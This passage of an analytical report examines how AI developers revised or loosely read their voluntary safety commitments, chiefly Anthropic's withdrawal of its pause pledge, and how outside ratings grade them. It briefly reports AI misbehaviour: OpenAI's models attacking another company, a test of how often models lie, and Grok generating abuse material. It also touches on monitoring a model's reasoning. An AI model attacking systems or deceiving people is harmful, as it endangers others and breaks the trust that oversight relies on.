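OpenAI left the clause unchanged for at least seven months after calling its wording ambiguous. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's governance, found in September that the company had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. On August 18, OpenAI had promised a broader update, following the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities.

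OpenAI put its note in a system card for one model and presented it as an explanation of what the framework's text had always meant. If that is what the text had always meant, the company had made no material change that SB 53 required it to justify. But if the critics are right, it used the system card to narrow a safety requirement without amending the framework.

The allegation treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow, but since May the company has used the Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. The new document has three tiers for cyberattacks. The middle tier closely matches the old definition of High capability, but OpenAI attaches no specific misalignment safeguard to it and promises only "appropriate" measures. A watchdog repeating the February allegation would now have much less text to rely on.

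Avoiding another such allegation may not have been the reason. OpenAI wrote the new document for both European and California rules, and it covers loss of control as a separate risk. Not For Private Gain nevertheless calls the document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI later tightened its safeguards in the disputed area. In a September 2026 policy post, it said that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, and that it had begun monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning. These measures are close to what the critics had wanted in February. But OpenAI adopted them after its models had attacked another company, so the attack probably had more influence than the criticism.

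### Google's late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google faced similar scrutiny in 2025, when it had no legal duty to follow its safety commitments. That March, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that summarizes a model's tests and limitations. It described the release as experimental. Google published a short card about three weeks later and more detailed safety results near the end of April. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping them.

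Google's delay was easier to judge than OpenAI's clause because anyone could compare the dates. Google could contest only whether its commitments required full documentation for an experimental release. Because the delay was so easy to check, critics found it easier to gather signatures from politicians who were not AI specialists. But the letter came four months after Google had published the missing results, and the signatories couldn't penalize Google, so the letter could influence only what the company did with later models.

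Google's later conduct was mixed. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations.

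A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from timing and test scores that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, so the public had used it for seven days without the right documentation. Google has not confirmed the watchdog's inference. Even if it is correct, the delay was about two weeks shorter than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. SB 53 had taken effect by then, so any improvement might reflect the law, the earlier criticism or ordinary changes in Google's release process.

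A numerical limit doesn't necessarily prevent such disputes, because the company may still decide which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

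## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite: what it cost to withdraw a pause pledge

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI left its promise in place and argued about what it meant. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic instead removed the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough, and published its reasons the same day. Because the change was public and needed little interpretation, the main unknown in this case is R, the penalty that audiences impose once they know.

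### The pause language before and after version 3.0

In version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic made a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model needed ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft once it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

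If Anthropic couldn't provide ASL-3 protections at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those fell short, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the risk was theft, delete the model's weights. It also promised to "pause training" of any model at least as capable as the original until it had the required security.

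The pledge had limits from the start. The instruction to pause training named only ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025. Because Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, the pledge for later models rested on the general commitment and a promise to specify the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that the 2023 original allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

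In version 3.0, Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which it defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

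Neither commitment covers a close race with a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that pausing alone in that situation could make the world less safe.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General commitment | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level | A recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
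| When Anthropic would stop | When it lacked the safeguards a model required | When it is clearly ahead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic must publish a comparison with rivals if it relies on one |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had dealt with misalignment, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with the written case now a recommendation to the industry |
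| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it deployed a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

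Anthropic has since added some softer language about pausing. In April, after comments from readers, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the July version, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy doesn't list. Nobody outside the company can check how strongly it considered pausing, so a hedged commitment has replaced a firmer one.

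### More information in place of the pledge

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more about its risks. Its Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones, and it must publish a discussion of any such model within 30 days of identifying it. SB 53 does not require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally, so the voluntary policy is stricter than the law on this point.

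Each report must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. If the company goes ahead partly because other developers' models are just as dangerous, it must describe what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

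Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets for security and other safety work. The company calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. In April, it reported meeting two of them by starting ambitious security projects and finishing an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

The exchange resembles braiding in that Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct and offered information that others can use to judge it. It differs in that a reader alarmed by a Risk Report has no power comparable to Bristol-Myers Squibb's right to stop funding. The pause pledge came closer to providing such a power than anything else in the old policy.

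### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability thresholds were harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

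Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that called for protection against state attackers. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably look like a false alarm, because the evidence of danger would still be unclear and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

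The pledge also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have severely damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The company's log partly supports his concern. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case, not necessarily a pause.

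Gilson and colleagues make a similar point about contracts, where heavy penalties discourage companies from admitting problems. Anthropic had set its own penalty, and its own finding would trigger it. One solution is to remove the penalty. Another is to keep the pledge but let someone outside the company, who wouldn't face that pressure, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says no well-established organisations yet review risk reports in this way. GovAI replies that the company could do more to help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

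Karnofsky also disputes that the threat of a pause made the old policy work. He believes that without something like that policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate, and he says they did so largely because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. If he is right, embarrassment and annoyed managers can still motivate staff without that threat, especially when the goals are achievable. He calls this an open question, and his evidence comes from inside a company whose policy he was defending.

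### The critics' case

GovAI worries most that the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. GovAI doubts that there would be the same reaction if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while defending the release.

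It also argues that Anthropic could have retained more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would hold Anthropic back far less than a pause, so competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

Others see the rewrite as proof that voluntary pledges fail under commercial pressure. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a reason that fits this prediction. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*,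 he said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to prefer the rewrite to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the exception in the footnote. Using the exception would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

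The disagreement is largely about whether a promise does any good before a company has to keep it. Karnofsky thinks this pledge did little good and distorted the company's work every day. GovAI thinks it gave the company more to lose by going ahead without safeguards, even though the company might still have done so. Both could be right, because having so much to lose deterred a reckless release but also discouraged an honest finding that a model was dangerous.

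### Revising a promise and breaking it

A company breaks a promise only when it acts against the text in force, so changing the text first counts as a revision. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic's board to amend the policy after consulting the Trust. The company had promised to publish any change before it took effect, but it published version 3.0 the day it took effect. The new text allows same-day publication. This lapse is a technicality at most, and nobody has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model that the old policy forbade.

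The distinction may offer little comfort to someone who relied on the pledge. A promise to stop matters only when the company has a lot to lose by stopping, and a company that can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches hasn't given up much. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments as including a delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as applying only if other developers delayed too.

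Some audiences did distinguish changing the rules from ignoring them. Gallagher lists Anthropic under "changing the rules" and xAI under "ignoring the rules", yet she considers Anthropic's case the most important because current laws can't address it. Mowshowitz wrote an essay about trust in the company and how far it had broken its promises. PC Gamer didn't make the distinction in its headline. The LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, as writing that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

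Karnofsky complains that many people regard any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable. If audiences punish an open revision as harshly as a breach, a company has more reason to leave the wording of its promise unchanged and interpret it loosely, which is harder to detect. An audience that wants honest disclosure should therefore penalize open revision less than a concealed breach. But if it doesn't penalize revision at all, a company can drop every promise without penalty just before it has to keep it.

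### Two documents, only one of them legally binding

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it described its scaling policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalize. It said that developers would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". It then wrote a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported its publication on December 19, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and noted that no other major developer had yet published such a plan.

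In its announcement, Anthropic said that the scaling policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. It also praised SB 53 for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. About nine weeks later, Anthropic openly abandoned its pause pledge.

Anthropic says the compliance document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. In one respect, this is broader than version 3.0 of the scaling policy, which no longer lists radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. But Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

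| Commitment | Where Anthropic makes it | Can California enforce it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess models against its tiers of risk | Compliance framework | Yes, as far as the text is definite |
| Protect model weights and respond to incidents as described | Compliance framework | Yes, as far as the text is definite |
| Keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Scaling policy | Only if the compliance framework repeats it |
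| Delay a highly capable model in the two competitor scenarios | Scaling policy | Only if the compliance framework repeats it |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Scaling policy | Not the duty to publish, though misleading statements in a report could break the law |
| Meet the Roadmap's goals | Scaling policy | No, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as binding either |

The law therefore requires Anthropic to be honest about catastrophic risk in both documents, but Anthropic only has to follow the compliance framework. This assumes that a developer can choose which of its documents counts as its framework under the Act, which no court has decided.

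Keeping the scaling policy separate from Anthropic's legal compliance framework probably made little difference to the pause pledge. If the scaling policy had been the legal framework, the company could still have deleted the pledge by publishing the new text with a justification within 30 days, and it did as much voluntarily. The separation would matter more if Anthropic broke a promise without first changing it. The Attorney General could then act on a breach of the compliance framework, but only the company's critics could respond to a breach of the more detailed scaling policy.

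OpenAI likewise divides its commitments between its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework. Both companies put their more specific promises in the document that the state can't enforce. Anthropic had its compliance document ready before SB 53 took effect, while OpenAI published its own three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

### Looking for a penalty

There is no public evidence that a customer left, an investor withdrew or an official took action because of the rewrite. Karnofsky describes a fair amount of discussion among employees about whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old pledge. Anthropic's policy rules out agreements that would stop staff from publicly criticizing the company over safety, so their contracts are a less likely explanation for any silence. In February, the company also gave staff a way to ask informally about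 possible violations of the policy. The clearest loss was that some people who follow AI safety closely stopped trusting Anthropic's commitments.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $14 billion on February 12 to more than $30 billion on April 6. The policy rewrite came near the beginning of that period.

This growth doesn't prove that the change did Anthropic no harm, because nobody knows what revenue would have been without it. If revenue would otherwise have reached $31 billion, the rewrite cost the company $1 billion a year, even though published revenue still doubled. Demand for AI was rising and Claude Opus 4.6 was new, so growth from other causes could easily hide a loss of that size. Businesses often sign contracts for a year or more, so a customer's decision in March not to renew might not reduce revenue until much later. Revenue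 also doesn't measure how many researchers turned down a job.

Customers would probably do little to punish a company in a case like this. A business that runs on Claude would suffer if Anthropic paused or withdrew a model, so the pledge was a commercial risk to the customers who were supposed to enforce it. Customers who objected would also have needed a better alternative. Gallagher considers the old policy the strongest safety commitment that any leading developer had made, so Anthropic could weaken it without necessarily falling behind its rivals. The British evidence on corporate misconduct also suggests a weak response, since customers there reacted much more to wrongs against themselves than to wrongs against outsiders.

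Investors face a similar conflict, because a pause would have delayed their returns. Withdrawing the pledge may have made Anthropic more attractive to both groups. R is the sum of every audience's reactions, so approval from customers and investors could outweigh the anger of researchers and commentators. Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares at the time, so nobody can measure a fall in its share price on the day of the announcement, as economists did for other kinds of misconduct.

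### Did reputation fail, or did it force an explanation?

One reading is that reputation failed to enforce the pledge. Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for safety, gave up its most important promise when its leaders could see it becoming a burden, and then grew faster than almost any company of its size. If informal enforcement couldn't hold Anthropic to that pledge, it is unlikely to work on a developer whose customers and staff expect less.

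On the other reading, reputation worked as enforcement because concern for it led Anthropic to account for the change. The company could have kept the pledge and declared every new model to be below the threshold. Instead, it published a long explanation, took on new reporting duties, and clarified the text within six weeks in response to readers. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and wished it had happened much faster. Fear of criticism may have slowed it down, though he doesn't say so, and drafting a new policy takes time anyway.

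The public record fits both readings, partly because Anthropic may have wanted to publish Risk Reports anyway. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- Internal drafts and board papers from 2025 could show whether Anthropic added the reports because it expected a backlash.
- The rates at which researchers accepted Anthropic's job offers, before and after February 24, could be compared with those at rival developers.
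- Records of lost contracts could show whether customers who had asked about safety policies left more often than those who hadn't.
- If another developer dropped a similar pledge without explaining itself and suffered no more than Anthropic did, the explanation probably wasn't something that audiences had demanded.

The most informative test of whether disclosure can replace the pause pledge would be a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that a model poses a serious risk and releases it anyway. If the report's audiences then made the company delay the model or strengthen its safeguards, the new disclosures would partly serve the purpose of the old pledge. If nothing followed, the pledge would have been replaced only by a promise to explain why the company hadn't stopped. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators, which could make it harder for the company to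 avoid admitting such a risk.

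## Outside ratings of developers' safety practices

Anthropic's critics and defenders each had to read its rewritten policy and decide how serious the change was. Most customers, investors and job applicants will never do that. With a rating, experts study the company and publish a grade, which gives these audiences a common judgement of whether its conduct is good enough. In the formula used earlier, a trusted rating raises q, the chance that audiences agree on a breach. It can also raise p, the chance that they discover the conduct, if the rater gets companies to disclose something new.

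A rater can also penalize vagueness by marking a company down for using a word like "appropriate", before anyone alleges a breach. But a low grade hurts a company only if people treat the company differently as a result.

### Who grades, and on what evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, started its *AI Safety Index* in 2024 and published the newest edition on July 7, 2026. The index is a deliberate attempt at informal enforcement. In a summary of the new edition, the institute says that competition may reward profits over safety, and that it wants to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

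The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They used the companies' own reports and policies, research papers, news coverage, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six subjects: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers whether a company is prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

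Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each expert graded the subjects closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each subject, then averaged the six subject grades to get each company's overall score.

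| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
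| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. On this scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+, so a slightly more lenient grader could have prevented its apparent decline.

Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. OpenAI disclosed that it had finished outside testing only "after some period of broad internal use". This bears on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned the risks of using a model inside the company. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use. An outsider would have struggled to learn the timing of OpenAI's tests from its policies, so in this case the index raised p.

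### Comparing the editions

The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* cites IEEE Spectrum as reporting that Anthropic came top with a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta. Anthropic has led from the start, but its overall grade has risen only to a C+. Meta's has risen more, to a D+ in 2026.

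A company's grade can change between editions even if its conduct doesn't. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous winter and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both under current harms. Trager also joined the panel. xAI's fall from a D to an F could be partly due to the new indicator on incidents, since the graders criticized the company over reports that its Grok models had generated child sexual abuse material. It could also be due to the graders having less information, because xAI did not answer this edition's survey, though it had answered earlier ones.

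### What the grades did with the broken pause pledges

The graders concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. They cited Anthropic's February rewrite and a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One grader wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said companies had backed away from commitments to release systems only with safeguards to match their capabilities.

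The panel's finding is the kind of shared judgement needed to enforce a vague promise. Four companies had each changed a long document at different times, and few readers would have followed all the changes. The panel combined them into one finding that a reporter could use, and Axios put it in the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The grades barely reflect Anthropic's withdrawal of its best-known promise. Anthropic kept its overall C+ and received the highest mark for safety frameworks, a B-. Even if the graders had lowered that mark to a D-, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped by only a third of a point, to about 2.33, which is still a C+. A job applicant who looked only at the overall grade would not learn about the withdrawal.

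The institute could reasonably reply that it grades the quality of a company's safety practices, not whether the company kept its word. The graders still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed among the nine companies. But high scores for transparency and research can raise a company's average enough to hide one important broken promise. Anyone trying to enforce a particular commitment needs the written findings, which take more effort to read and are harder to compare.

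### Scoring the text of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, dealt more directly with hedged wording in their study of twelve frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if its text didn't mention the subject, and 100 percent if the text could hardly be better. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

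One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, governance, and two others reviewed all the results. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

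| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | All leading practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The 54 percent figure weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical, since at least one company has already made each of them. The largest gap is in governance, where a company could copy G42's management risk committee or Anthropic's dedicated safety executive without new scientific research. One company might still be unable to adopt everything at once, and a small developer might find some of the practices too expensive.

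Copying one another's practices would help companies least with their vaguest promises. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Raters can point out this problem, but no company has a good definition of "acceptable" risk for the others to copy.

Legislation may make this kind of scoring more useful. SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, since the state can more easily enforce a precise promise. Ratings that reward precision counteract this incentive. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that frameworks exist to create that accountability.

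A score also goes out of date when the company rewrites the document. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

### When raters disagree

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The watchdog ailabwatch, which judged a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only commitments in the framework. They say Meta's was more explicit about how harm could happen, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases.

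The explanation makes sense, but Meta could still cite one rating and its critics another. Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have the same problem on a larger scale. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six agencies' ratings and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between them. If AI safety ratings multiply in the same way, each new one could lower q instead of raising it. So far, the two raters at least agree that Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second.

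### The White House commitments and the meaning of silence

A third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored companies on what they had publicly shown they did. Sixteen companies signed up to the eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave no credit for conduct that a company had not disclosed.

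OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that scored zero gave the public no way to check whether it had kept its promise, but it may still have protected its weights. Its security team may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The Future of Life Institute decided not to grade this kind of security spending because companies rarely disclose it.

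A company's silence about a promise is more suspicious when most companies that keep the promise publish evidence of it. As an invented example, suppose that 70 percent of companies keep a certain promise and that those that break it publish nothing. If four in five of the companies that keep it publish evidence, a silent company has only about a 32 percent chance of having kept it. If only one in five publish evidence, the chance is about 65 percent, so silence reveals very little. Publishing test reports is now common, so a missing test report is more suspicious than a missing description of security measures.

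### Whether companies improve after a bad rating

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel tested this with environmental ratings in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). The rating agency KLD advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. When KLD expanded its coverage, it rated many companies for the first time, for reasons unrelated to any change in their conduct. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the environmental performance of several hundred companies, using the federal data on toxic releases that King and Lenox had used to study Responsible Care.

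Companies with poor ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap. Because the researchers measured pollution, better paperwork alone can't explain the result. The result also suggests that an outside rating can work where the chemical industry's self-assessment didn't.

The two conditions suggest that ratings will improve what AI developers write sooner than they change which models developers release. Companies have good reason to improve their safety frameworks after a bad rating, because rewriting a framework takes little work and California and the European Union have both given frameworks legal importance. Delaying a valuable model, however, is extremely expensive. KLD's ratings also went to people deciding where to invest, which gave companies an obvious reason to care.

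The survey is the clearest evidence that AI companies respond at all. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, presented five leading companies' participation as a win for transparency. Companies have no duty to answer the survey, and they wouldn't have written these answers without the index. But participation is one of the 37 indicators, so a company gets some credit just for replying.

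Other improvements have several possible causes. Meta published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, but it had also changed its AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. In its list of each company's progress, the institute does not attribute any improvement to an earlier grade.

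A policy change can closely follow a recommendation without being a response to it. The July version of Anthropic's policy, which added a line about considering a pause, took effect one day after the institute recommended that Anthropic restore its pause commitment. But Anthropic's board has to approve each change, so the company had almost certainly settled the wording before the index came out.

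SaferAI influenced G42 by using its expertise to help write the company's framework, so the framework's high score doesn't show that G42 feared a low one. Better evidence of reputational pressure would be a company's statement that it changed a safeguard because of a grade, or a change that matched a rater's recommendation and that neither law nor competition required.

### Who might act on a grade

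The institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the winter 2025 edition.

The grades have also reached business customers. eWeek, many of whose readers work in business technology, reported in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the results raised questions about suppliers' governance. It also warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. For example, a hospital can't tell from an overall C+ whether a model will leak patient records. The article isn't evidence that anyone chose a supplier because of the grades.

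A grade would have more force if it had automatic consequences, as credit ratings sometimes do. Some investors are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating, and some loan contracts raise the interest rate after a downgrade. A downgraded borrower therefore loses money without each lender having to decide whether to punish it. A large customer or a government could refuse to buy from any developer that scored below a C for its safety framework. That rule would currently exclude Meta and xAI but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

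Insurers could do the same by charging more to cover companies that use poorly rated models. So far, however, they have more reason to examine the product they insure, because a claim is more likely to come from an agent that gives a customer wrong information than from a developer's vague policy on biological weapons. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI agents, has developed its own standard and uses audits of individual products.

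### Disputes over judgement and fairness

Any grade for "good enough" conduct depends on the graders. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets experts choose their own weights, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. The institute says experts need discretion to emphasize what they think is critical, but acknowledges that this makes their grading less consistent. Stelling and colleagues also accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree, and they publish their reasoning so that readers can check it.

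The institute also organized the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and one of the indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. A company could disagree with the statement and still keep every promise in its framework. Another grader, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose general counsel publicly criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose panel members who had no conflicts of interest, but a company that dislikes its grade can easily portray the panel as a group of critics.

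According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was very disappointed by Mistral's result and that the company had ignored repeated requests to answer the survey. This explains why the graders had little information but doesn't address the objection. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, as it promised to do in Seoul.

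### Better documents without better conduct

The institute admits that it generally has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. But they argue that companies should publish the practices being scored, so a poor framework is a fault even if the company's actual practices are better than the framework suggests.

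That reply covers only careful companies. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month later, omitted them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results. A rater scoring the final text can penalize xAI for the missing thresholds, but the score won't reflect that Grok 4 exceeded them or lacked a model card.

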